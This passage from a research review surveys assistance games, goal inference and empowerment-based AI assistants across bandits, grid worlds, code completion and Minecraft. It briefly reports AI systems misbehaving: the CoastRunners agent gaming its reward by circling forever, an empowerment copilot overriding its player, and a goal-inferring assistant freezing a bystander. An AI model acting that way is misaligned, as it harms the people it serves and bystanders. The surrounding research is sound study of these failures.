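With the right assistant, a learner using win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player. Extra reward is the same as less regret, so the regrets calculated from the table are about 7.3 for this learner alone and about 9.2 with an assistant that expected a noisy expert.

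The largest loss came from pairing an ε-greedy learner with the assistant for a noisy expert. These two players behave identically, except that the expert favours the best arm and the learner favours the best arm so far. The wrong assistant helped only one learner, the upper credible limit player, probably because that player's suggestions were noisy enough for smoothing to be useful.

An assistant that models the person as a learner can still make them do worse if it assumes the wrong learning strategy. The assistant trained for win-stay-lose-shift made the ε-greedy and upper credible limit players do worse, and the one trained for the Gittins index hurt every player except upper credible limit. But the assistant trained for ε-greedy helped all four imperfect learners. If this held for people, a rough model of how they learn could be enough, but a test with five artificial strategies can't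 establish that.

The Gittins player's loss of 0.71 comes from imperfect training, because an assistant that copied the player's suggestions would have lost nothing. Chan also ran a conventional POMDP solver for hours on some of the environments and confirmed that PPO's policies were optimal there, though he later regretted not including more of these checks in the paper.

Two further measurements support the theory. Chan and colleagues estimated the payoffs from a person's first five suggestions, once with the correct model of learning and once assuming the person was a noisy expert. For three of the five learners, the second estimate gave the true payoffs a lower probability than the uniform starting guess did, so watching the person made the estimate worse. They also found that the more a learner's first five suggestions revealed about the best arm, the lower the regret with assistance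 (correlation −0.82). Less random learners were generally easier to help.

In another version of the game, the assistant chose in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. Assistants trained for learners typically tried the arms evenly so that the person could see the payoffs, then let the person choose for a while, and finally pulled the arm the person seemed to prefer. An assistant trained for a noisy expert skipped the initial trials, since an expert has nothing to learn from them. Win-stay-lose-shift lost much of its advantage in this version, because the person's signals were now real pulls that could earn nothing.

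### What the simplification left out

The project began during Chan's 2017 internship at Berkeley with a broader model called cooperative reinforcement learning. After a conference rejected that version in 2018, the team narrowed it to bandits. In 2026, Chan thought this had removed much of what made the idea interesting, but he still defended the central point that people often discover their preferences by experience and that an assistant should take this into account. He considered the main contributions to be the result about treating a learner as an expert and the use of deep reinforcement learning to solve the problem. He found it fairly obvious that a clear signaller makes a good partner, and he thought the information bound showed competence more than it advanced the subject.

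Chan also thought the setting might be too simple to be interesting, and that a small application with real human data would have made the paper much stronger. Training a network against a known simulated learner does not address the harder question of how to model a real one. He saw little later AI safety work building on the paper, mainly because assistance games were hard to apply to large models.

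Some human data already existed from a related game. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 people played thirty rounds with six slot machines. The roles were reversed, so the program, which could also see the payoffs, suggested a machine and the person decided which one to play. People playing alone had an average regret of 23, about the same as UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less often. A version of UCB that explored less as the game went on had a regret of 22 alone, one point better than the original, but people paired with it did six points better than people paired with the original. A much weaker algorithm, with a regret of 36 alone, made about as good a partner as UCB.

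People switched to the program's suggestion only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game, but the suggestions changed what they chose later. Without help, people took 5.4 rounds on average to pick what the modified algorithm would have suggested. With help, they took fewer than two. Chan's simulated learners change their choices only because of payoffs, so they can't reproduce this effect. Pandya and colleagues also sorted the players into two groups by how they explored, and more players in each group did best with an algorithm that explored as they did. The researchers sorted the players by hand after seeing the data, so this division needs a separate test. The experiment also used points from slot machines, and learning which machine gives the most points may differ from learning one's own tastes.

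### When the learner is biased

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a person who learns from payoffs but misjudges them in the way cumulative prospect theory describes, weighing losses more heavily than gains and overweighting small probabilities. The assistant sees what kind of outcome each choice produced but not how much it is worth to the person. It looks for values that would explain the person's past choices, given the bias, and then reverses the bias to estimate the true values. The assistant knew the exact parameters of the bias, which it would not know for a real person.

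In games with two arms and 300 rounds, the assistant's benefit was small. When the riskier arm was better, the biased player earned 82.0 alone and 84.1 with the assistant, compared with 100.4 for an unbiased player. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safer arm was better, the biased player earned 161.4 alone and 159.2 with the assistant, because caution was an advantage in that game and the assistant corrected it. The method treats risk aversion as an error, which is right only if the person would not endorse it on reflection.

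### Inferring preferences from a learner's choices

How well an assistant can help people who are still learning what they like depends on how much it can infer from their choices. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner's choices can reveal more than an expert's. Someone trying out restaurants takes longer to give up on one that is nearly as good as the best, so an assistant can estimate how much worse each restaurant is from how long they keep going back. It couldn't learn this from someone who always eats at the best one. The paper proves that the error in the estimate for an option cannot, in general, shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tries it. It also gives methods that reach this rate when the learner follows either of two standard bandit algorithms.

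Those methods rely on knowing which algorithm the learner uses. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner who tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best. Its regret per round shrinks towards zero, but its choices reveal only which option is best.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer under much weaker assumptions. If the observer knows only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero, it can learn which option is best but not how much the person values the others. A viewer who watches a thriller every night may like all genres equally or may enjoy nothing else, and no method can tell which. The observer can match such a learner by predicting that the best option is whatever the learner chose last, but repeating that choice would not help the person learn faster.

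The observer can infer more from a learner who keeps choosing somewhat at random but picks better options more often. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the person's estimate of its reward and $\beta$ measures how consistently they pick what they think is best. Once the person's estimates have settled, a viewer who picks thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30% must value thrillers more by $\ln(0.6/0.3)/\beta \approx 0.69/\beta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks over time if the person's own estimates improve fast enough. The method requires the observer to know $\beta$ and the person to keep sometimes choosing worse options forever, even after learning what they like.

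Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner currently believes, which may differ from the true payoffs. They assume that the learner picks each arm with a probability that depends on its estimated mean $\mu_a$ and the learner's uncertainty $\sigma_a$ about it. An observer who knows the learner's starting uncertainty and the noise in the rewards can calculate $\sigma_a$ from the number of pulls. If it also knows the probability $q_a$ of each choice, the difference between the learner's estimates for two arms is

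$$\mu_b - \mu_a = \sigma_b\, v^{-1}(q_b) - \sigma_a\, v^{-1}(q_a)$$

where $v$ is the function that the learner uses to turn estimates into probabilities. When the learner settles on one arm, the other probabilities approach zero, and a tiny error in measuring them produces a huge error in the estimated difference. The observer therefore has to learn what it can while the learner is still exploring.

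In one experiment, Petriconi and colleagues measured the probabilities by counting choices in batches of 500 to 2,000, during which the learner did not update its beliefs. A person deciding where to eat makes one choice at a time and learns from each meal, so an assistant would need some other way to estimate these probabilities. All these observers only watch the learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open how much more an observer could infer if it could also choose what the learner tries next, as Chan's assistant can.

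## How well did assistants work when the possible goals were few?

Chan's assistants worked on slot-machine problems, so they never had to fetch anything, plan a route or interpret a request. Between 2019 and 2024, three other projects built assistants for tasks that involve such things. Two of them allowed at most twelve possible goals. The third, whose assistant planned day trips, allowed more than a million, but the assistant considered only about a thousand of them.

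### Learning signals from a machine partner

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two neural networks together on a collecting game. Ten objects of two kinds, such as lemons and plums, lie on a 5 × 5 grid, and the goal is to collect one of the two kinds. One network, the partner, knows which kind to collect, and the other, the assistant, does not. Both players gain 1 point for each object of the right kind they collect and lose 1 point for each of the wrong kind. The game ends after ten steps, and the assistant does not see the score during play.

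Both networks learned by Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The players could communicate only by moving. Because the players learned at the same time, the method optimizes a pair of policies together instead of finding a best response to a fixed human model. After training, a person takes the partner's place.

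A network trained to play alone scored 4.0 on average. A partner and an assistant together scored 4.6, or 4.9 if the assistant knew the goal. The assistant helped more when the partner lost 0.4 points for every step. The lone player then scored 1.2 and the pair 3.6, of which the assistant earned 3.2. With an assistant that had no memory, the pair scored only 2.0. In some of these games the partner stayed still, and the assistant inferred the goal from that.

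In other versions of the game, the players learned more elaborate signals. When they could see only neighbouring squares, the assistant walked beside the partner until the partner did something that revealed the goal, then left to collect objects on its own. In another version, a short corridor held a single object, and the assistant already knew the goal in half the games. The partner lost points for each step, so it had little reason to reveal the goal unprompted. An assistant that did not know the goal learned to ask by moving into the partner's view. The partner then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if it was the right kind. The assistant earned 0.5 points per game, the maximum possible if half the objects are the right kind.

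Woodward and colleagues tested assistants with people, using a version in which the networks saw the game as an image. Ten participants each played twenty games with an assistant and twenty alone. They averaged 4.2 points with help and 3.8 without, a statistically significant difference. Assistants paired with their machine partners averaged 4.6.

The assistants did worse with people because they sometimes misread their goals. In 12% of games, the assistant collected the wrong kind of object throughout. The other games averaged 4.7 points, which implies that the 12% averaged only about half a point, much less than the participants would have scored alone.

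Woodward and colleagues attribute the errors to the two networks having adapted their signals to each other. In the version with restricted views, for instance, a trained pair tended to begin every game by moving in the same direction, but the direction differed from one training run to the next. An assistant can learn only from behaviour that came up in training, and nothing there made the machine partner act like a person. The researchers suggested training each assistant with a population of partners, which would at least stop it from relying on a single partner's habits.

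Training was also unreliable. With images as input, 75% of runs collapsed under the original method, and 64% failed under a modified one in which the two networks shared an estimate of how well the game was going.

### Advising instead of acting

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by Sebastiaan De Peuter and Samuel Kaski, describes an assistant that leaves the decisions to the person. The assistant suggests an action, the person accepts or ignores it, and the assistant learns from the response. It has to infer the person's biases as well as their goal, because a biased person may turn down good advice.

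In the human model, the person first chooses an action $a$ and then compares it with the suggestion $a'$. The probability of switching is

$$P(a \to a') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(Q(a') - Q(a))}}$$

where $Q$ is how good the person thinks each action is and $\beta$ measures how reliably they tell good from bad. With $\beta = 20$, a person accepts a suggestion that seems better by 0.1 about 88% of the time and one that seems worse by 0.1 about 12% of the time. A bias changes $Q$. The assistant keeps a joint belief over goals and biases and updates it by Bayes' rule after every response.

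The assistant chooses its advice by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and favours those that turn out well. Each simulation draws one goal and one bias from the assistant's belief and plays out a few suggestions and responses as if both were correct. The search tree has a separate branch for each response, so the assistant can value a suggestion partly for what the response would reveal.

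In one task, a simulated traveller picked from 100 sights for a twelve-hour day out. The traveller's goal was a limit on admission costs and a yes or no for each of 20 topics, which gives more than a million combinations of topics. About half the travellers also refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Without a model of this habit, an assistant could mistake a refusal for lack of interest. After two responses, the assistant that modelled it was 95% accurate in identifying which travellers had it. After eleven responses, its travellers had better trips than those whose assistants assumed that everyone had the habit or that no one did.

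The second task was to manage the stock of three products over 50 time steps. The simulated managers tended to overestimate or underestimate demand.

| Who made the decisions | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Reward learner that took over after ten steps | 165.6 |
| Manager with advice that assumed no bias | 175.5 |
| Manager with advice that inferred the bias | 185.5 |
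| Program that knew the true reward | 187.6 |

An adviser that ignored bias provided more than four-fifths of the improvement, so most of it came from having an adviser at all. The adviser also planned far more thoroughly than the simulated manager.

De Peuter and Kaski tested the method only on simulated people, and the assistant's model of these people was the same one that generated their behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that nobody is likely to have a perfect model of a real person and that they did not test what happens when the model is wrong. Advice is safer than direct action only if people reject bad suggestions, and the model assumes they usually do.

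The trip planner represented its belief with 1,024 sampled combinations of goal and bias, which it never replaced. There were over a million possible sets of interests, so the true one was usually missing from the sample, and late in the process the assistant assigned high probability to estimates that were still wrong. The advice remained useful because the traveller could ignore it. Planning one trip took about ten hours of processor time, or roughly twenty minutes for each of the thirty interactions.

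### Combining actions with instructions

People also say what they want, though often incompletely. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Lance Ying and colleagues built CLIPS, a system that uses a person's actions to help interpret their instructions (*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*). In its main test, a person in a grid of locked doors wants one of four coloured gems. The assistant can fetch keys and open doors but cannot pick up gems. The person might take a few steps and ask for "the red key" when there are three red keys, or ask for one red key when the route needs two.

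The human model assumes that the person works out a plan for both players, follows their own part of it with some random errors, and puts a few of its steps into words. For each possible goal, CLIPS computes such a plan. A language model then estimates how likely a person with that plan would be to phrase a request in the words they used. If the person's movements are $a$ and the instruction is $u$, the belief becomes

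$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(u \mid \theta)$$

Suppose the movements leave the yellow and blue gems equally likely to be the goal. If someone who wants the yellow gem would make this request 40% of the time and someone who wants the blue gem would make it 10% of the time, the request raises the probability that the goal is the yellow gem to 80%.

The formula leaves out the assistant's own moves, although the person's plan covers both players. If CLIPS counted those moves as evidence, an assistant that had stood still would infer that the person wanted a gem they could get without help.

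CLIPS then uses QMDP, the approximation from the pie example, to choose the action with the lowest expected cost under its belief. When the person asks it to open a red door and there are two, CLIPS opens the one that leads to both of the likely gems. But QMDP assigns no value to gathering information, so CLIPS does not ask questions.

On 30 of these puzzles, CLIPS gave the true gem an average probability of 74%. The instruction alone gave 55%, and the movements alone gave 31%, little better than the 25% from guessing. Assistants that took instructions literally needed about one and a half times as many steps to finish. In a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks, such as setting a table, CLIPS gave the true task a probability of 63%, compared with 37% from instructions alone and 25% from movements alone.

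The study also recruited 100 people, who watched the puzzles and judged which gem the player wanted and how the assistant should help. Their judgments of the goal correlated closely with those of CLIPS (0.93), and they gave the true gem an average probability of 67%. None of them played with the assistant, whose partner was a program that followed a good plan and carried on alone if the assistant seemed unhelpful.

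GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images, gave the true gem a probability of only 29% and often misread the picture. Later language models did better on similar puzzles. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) adapted 16 of the grids and presented them as text. With seven worked examples, GPT-4o identified the goal in 85% of 20 problems, compared with 80% for 52 students. With only the two examples that the students had seen, it scored 50%.

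### The three assistants compared

| Project | Possible goals | Human model | People in the study | Main obstacle to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward and colleagues | 2 | A network trained with the assistant | 10 players: 4.2 points with help, 3.8 alone | Signals suited to a machine partner |
| *Zero-Shot Assistance* | Over a million sets of interests, 1,024 samples | A formula with adjustable biases | None | Slow planning, and only simulated people |
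| CLIPS | 4 gems, or 6–12 household tasks | A near-rational planner who describes the plan | 100 judges, none playing with the assistant | Checking every goal, and assuming near-rational people |

Laidlaw and colleagues say that the human models used by Woodward (neural networks) and CLIPS (a planner) can differ substantially from real behaviour. CLIPS allows for random errors and infers how error-prone each person is. But if a person misreads the map and walks purposefully towards the wrong door, the error isn't random, and the assistant would take it as strong evidence that they want a different gem.

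### Beyond a fixed list

CLIPS also has to plan for every goal on its list. In the gem puzzles it combined four gems with four assumptions about how much each player minds effort, and it updated a plan for each of the 16 combinations at every step. It also listed the instructions a person might give. If a plan has ten steps worth mentioning, there are 175 ways to mention up to three of them. Planning time grows only in proportion to the number of goals, but the number of goals can grow exponentially with the size of the task. The Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, far too many for this approach.

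A list of possible goals can also leave out the one the person has. The table-setting task had twelve goals: one to four places, each with plates alone, with cutlery, or with cutlery and bowls. Setting the table for five therefore had a prior probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence could raise it.

One remedy is to generate likely goals as the evidence comes in. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a game in which an observer guesses the word that someone is spelling with lettered blocks. Each round allowed between 145 and 807 words. The program completes the letters stacked so far into a few plausible words, then discards those that would make the player's moves wasteful. If the stack reads "ink", it may propose "pink", but it drops that guess when the player covers the P block with a T. The program was about as accurate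 as one that checked every word, and its guesses were closer to those of 100 participants. It only guessed the word and did not help build it. It also relied on knowing which letters tend to go together, and an assistant for another task would need a comparable source of good guesses.

Language models are one possible source for the list of goals. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had a model read a description of a situation and write its rules and possible goals as code, which a separate program used for Bayesian inference. On tests that included the gem puzzles, this matched human judgments better than asking much larger models, such as OpenAI's o3, directly for the answer. A programmer doesn't have to write the list by hand, but the inference still considers only the goals on it.

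*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) presents a cooking robot that can infer which dish a person wants even if the dish is not in a predefined set. Unlike CLIPS, the robot can ask questions, such as whether the person wants red or white sauce, when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the interruption. It made significantly fewer mistakes than the alternatives tested.

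The tasks have stayed small. In *MindZero*, a 2026 project, the assistant must come up with possible goals itself, but the person it helps is only trying to put together two blocks of particular colours. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) still describes one main family of proactive robots as needing the full set of goals and a ready-made human model. Another family predicts the person's next actions without inferring the goal.

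## Can an assistant help without working out the goal?

An assistant that infers goals can fail in two ways that more computing power won't fix. Its list of possible goals may leave out the person's actual goal, and its model of human behavior may lead it to misinterpret what the person does. Some researchers therefore propose that the assistant should increase the person's ability to reach whatever they might want and leave the choice to them, instead of guessing their goal.

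Empowerment measures how much influence a person's actions have over what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), illustrate it with a robot that controls four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C. A robot that tries to infer the destination guesses B, which is wrong. A robot that maximises empowerment opens both B and C, because they lead to different places. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. The person can then walk through C without the robot needing to know that this was the goal.

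### Counting possible futures

If each action has only one possible outcome, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes they can bring about. With all four doors shut, the person can only stay in the room, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Opening B raises it to 1 bit, and opening C as well raises it to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Opening A and D does not increase it.

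When outcomes are uncertain, empowerment is the most information that the person's actions could carry about the future. Let $A$ be the person's next $T$ actions, $S_T$ the state that follows them and $H$ entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The empowerment of state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} \left[ H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s) \right]$$

The first term measures how varied the possible futures are, and the second measures how uncertain the future remains once the actions are known. If a wind blew the person into a random room whatever they did, the futures would be varied but the two terms would cancel, so the person's empowerment would be zero. The formula contains neither $\theta$ nor a model of what the person will do, since the maximum is taken over every way they could act.

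### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues first compared this approach with goal inference on a grid where a simulated person stood trapped between heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. They ran 100 trials with random goals and estimated empowerment by counting the different end states of 1,000 simulated futures. These are the results when the person started in the centre with a block on each side:

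| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Assistant that knew the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal, because the person then waited next to the block and the assistant learned nothing more. With a better model of human behavior, the assistant could have treated the waiting as evidence about the goal, so these failures count against this version of goal inference more than against assistance games in general. Empowerment avoided these failures, but the person took nearly twice as many steps as with accurate inference from a short list of possible goals.

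The second test used Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, which could override their inputs. The copilots saw the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags. Training rewarded both copilots for landing in the right place and gave one of them a bonus for empowerment, estimated from how widely the craft's final positions varied in ten random simulations.

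The empowerment bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. The copilot had learned to keep the craft slow and stable, which made it easier to steer. Participants also rated it higher than the copilot without the bonus for making parts of the task easier (6.4 versus 5.55 out of 7). Both copilots also learned from successful landings, so the study shows that empowerment helps when added to a task reward, but not that it is enough alone. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

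### Looking many steps ahead

Random simulations become less informative as the world gets larger, because most random sequences of actions achieve nothing. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead measure the influence of the actions that the person actually takes, which they call effective empowerment. They pick a future state $s^+$ a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, and calculate

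$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

The ratio measures how much more likely the future state becomes once the person's action $a^H$ is known. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this quantity over the whole game.

Myers and colleagues estimate the ratio by contrastive learning, which trains networks to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. A matching pair is a moment in a game and a state that followed it. A mismatched pair combines the moment with a future state from another example. The networks turn each item into a list of numbers and learn to make the dot product of the two lists large for matching pairs and small for mismatched ones. The dot product then approximates the logarithm of how much likelier the future state is after this moment than in general.

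One network takes the actions of both players as input, and another takes only the assistant's. Subtracting the second network's product from the first's leaves the logarithm of the ratio above, plus a constant that does not affect which policy is best. If knowing the person's action makes a future state twice as likely, the logarithm is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The assistant receives the difference as its reward and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning.

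On Du's grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as the old one but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks it did much better, while the old method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested the new method in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, with a simulated person trained to imitate recorded players. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

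| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du's method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Reward inference did no better than random moves in the first two kitchens and much worse in the third, so the empowerment assistant beat a weak version of reward inference. No real people took part in the experiment.

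Myers and colleagues also derive a link between empowerment and reward. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the discounted sum of effective empowerment and $J$ is the person's expected return averaged over possible goals, then for a long enough horizon

$$J \geq \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the person chooses better actions. More empowerment raises the minimum that the person can expect to earn, but their actual reward could still fall. The result also assumes that the person can reach every state and that no state is more likely to be desirable than any other. In a building game, a random heap of blocks would then be as likely a goal as a cottage.

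### Completing only the predictable code

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to programming assistants, which often start well and then write a long block of code based on a wrong assumption. They reason that when the next few words of a program are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write those words and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

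Their method, called Empower, needs only a collection of finished programs.

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of the text that actually follows, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a threshold chosen in advance.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation.

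With $\eta = 0.32$, the combined probability of the tokens has to stay above about 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 60%, the combined probability is 90% after three tokens and 54% after four, so the assistant learns to write three.

A token's unpredictability is only loosely connected to empowerment. It limits how much information the token can carry about the future, so a predictable token must have little influence. But an unpredictable token may also have little influence. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does.

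Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 programming contest problems, with another language model simulating the programmer. For an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. Some alternatives always wrote ten or twenty tokens, so the gain came from choosing where to stop and not only from writing less.

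They then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people used two assistants on the same problem. One was trained with Empower at a looser threshold ($\eta = 4$, or about 6%), and the other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the accepted characters (9.6 per suggestion, compared with 12.9).

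The Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. People may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less. The results do not show whether people finished their programs sooner, and contest problems differ from most professional code.

### Keeping options open is not reaching a goal

Many goals involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options would have a reason to discourage them from having the child.

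Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, found a small version of this problem. They trained a helper to maximise another agent's choices, measured by the number or variety of states that agent could reach. In a foraging game that required cooperation to collect apples, this helper did about as well as one trained on the other agent's own reward. But in a maze where the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, a helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers few choices. A helper that looked further ahead and gave more weight to later choices stayed out of the way. The researchers also tried Du's method, looking 1, 3 and 12 steps ahead, but no setting led the helper to both open a door the other agent needed and leave the corridor clear.

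Even an assistant that looks further ahead may give a person influence over things they don't care about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this with a choice between two interfaces. One lets the person achieve any of four possible goals within three steps. The other is a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so over three steps the board allows 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. The useful interface allows only 13, or 3.7 bits, because the person reaches one of the four goals at one of the three steps or never reaches any. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore gives the person the switches.

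Effective empowerment avoids the problem in this example, because a person pursuing a goal would not bother with the switches. But it can stay the same when a change makes the person worse off. Suppose each of two buttons produces the outcome on its label 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. If a person is equally likely to want either outcome, their choice of button carries 0.9 bits of information about the result. Swapping the wires doesn't change this figure, even though someone who trusts the labels would then never get what they want.

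Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, respond by redefining a person's power as the ability to attain goals. For each possible goal $g$, they estimate the discounted probability $C_g$ that the person would achieve it if they tried, and then calculate

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta > 1$ gives extra weight to goals that the person can attain reliably. Someone certain to attain any of four goals has 2 bits of power, and useless switches add nothing. The assistant still forms no belief about which goal the person has. But it now needs a set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, which are two of the things that empowerment was meant to avoid. The proposal is theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper.

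### Finishing the job

An assistant that acts only when it can confidently predict a person's next action can dig the foundation of a house but cannot choose where the windows go. Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistant of this kind, modelled on autocomplete tools, in their Minecraft game. It reduced the number of actions a simulated builder took from 245 to 240, while the assistant trained with AssistanceZero, which predicts the goal, reduced it to 179. The autocomplete assistant was not trained to maximise empowerment, but it followed much the same rule as Empower.

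Supporters of empowerment could reply that an assistant trained on their objective can still guess at people's goals. If a person lays one row of blocks and the assistant responds by building the house they have in mind, that row has a large influence on the future. Maximising effective empowerment over a long enough horizon could therefore lead an assistant to learn what people's actions mean. In Overcooked, the assistant trained by Myers and colleagues waited for the person to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot. But another pot was already nearly full, and a partner trying to finish a dish would probably have filled that one first.

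Goal inference and empowerment can lead to the same help when the assistant knows almost nothing about the goal. The robot in the pie example makes the crust because it is useful for every filling, and an empowering assistant would have a similar reason to make it. Once Alice names a filling, a robot playing an assistance game gives up the other two pies, but an assistant that values options for their own sake has no reason to. Goal inference should therefore do better when people's actions reveal their goals and the useful help depends on those goals, as in cooking a particular dish or decorating a house. Empowerment should do better when the same help serves almost any goal, as in steadying a spacecraft, or when a wrong guess would do serious harm and the assistant's model of the person is poor. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two, since in their grid switching to empowerment would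 have freed the person whenever goal inference got stuck.

The balance also depends on how good goal inference becomes. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that infers a person's goal while sharing control with them. Eleven of the 12 people who tried it preferred it to the alternatives. Some complained that one of the alternatives kept interrupting them with wrong guesses, the failure that empowerment is meant to prevent.

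The closest recent work to a direct comparison measures harm to other people instead of help. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained empowerment and goal-inferring assistants on 400 random grid layouts that a user shared with a bystander. They counted how often each assistant left the bystander with less influence than a randomly acting assistant would have. When the assistants could only push boxes, this happened in 43% of layouts for empowerment and 49% for goal inference. When they could move any box and also freeze the bystander, it happened in 27% for empowerment and 96% for goal inference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

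Nobody appears to have compared strong versions of goal inference and empowerment maximisation on how much they help real people. Du and Myers tested goal inference only with simulated people, Ellis's comparisons leave out assistants that infer goals, and the comparisons in *AssistanceZero* leave out assistants that maximise empowerment.

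## What did the Minecraft competitions without reward functions show?

A machine that helps someone build a house has to know what a good house is, and nobody has written a formula that scores one. The MineRL BASALT competitions, held in 2021 and 2022, were public contests on tasks of this kind in Minecraft. MineRL is a software toolkit for training agents in the game, and BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. Five of the 2021 organisers (Rohin Shah, Neel Alex, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan) also co-wrote *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. In their proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) hoped that agents would eventually infer what large projects people were working on and help with them. The contests tested an earlier step, getting an agent to do a task that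 its designer can describe but cannot score automatically.

Hand-written rewards often lead to unintended behavior. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that earned points for collecting bonus items learned to circle forever instead of finishing the race. Shah and colleagues also wanted a game whose design does not reveal the goal. In many Atari games a wrong move kills the player, so agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well without seeing a reward. Minecraft lets a player do almost anything, so an agent can learn only from people that its task is to make a waterfall.

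### Four tasks in plain English

Both contests used the same four tasks. The time limits are those of 2022.

- Find a natural cave, without digging down to one, and end the game inside it (3 minutes).
- Make a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then move to a good viewpoint and "photograph" it by ending the game there (5 minutes).
- Build a pen next to a village house and lure two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village (5 minutes).
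- Build a new house in the style of the village, again without harming it, and show it from all sides (12 minutes).

Entrants submitted a separate agent for each task and could build it using any method that took no hidden information from the game's software. The organisers checked the leading entries by retraining them, with a limit of four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback.

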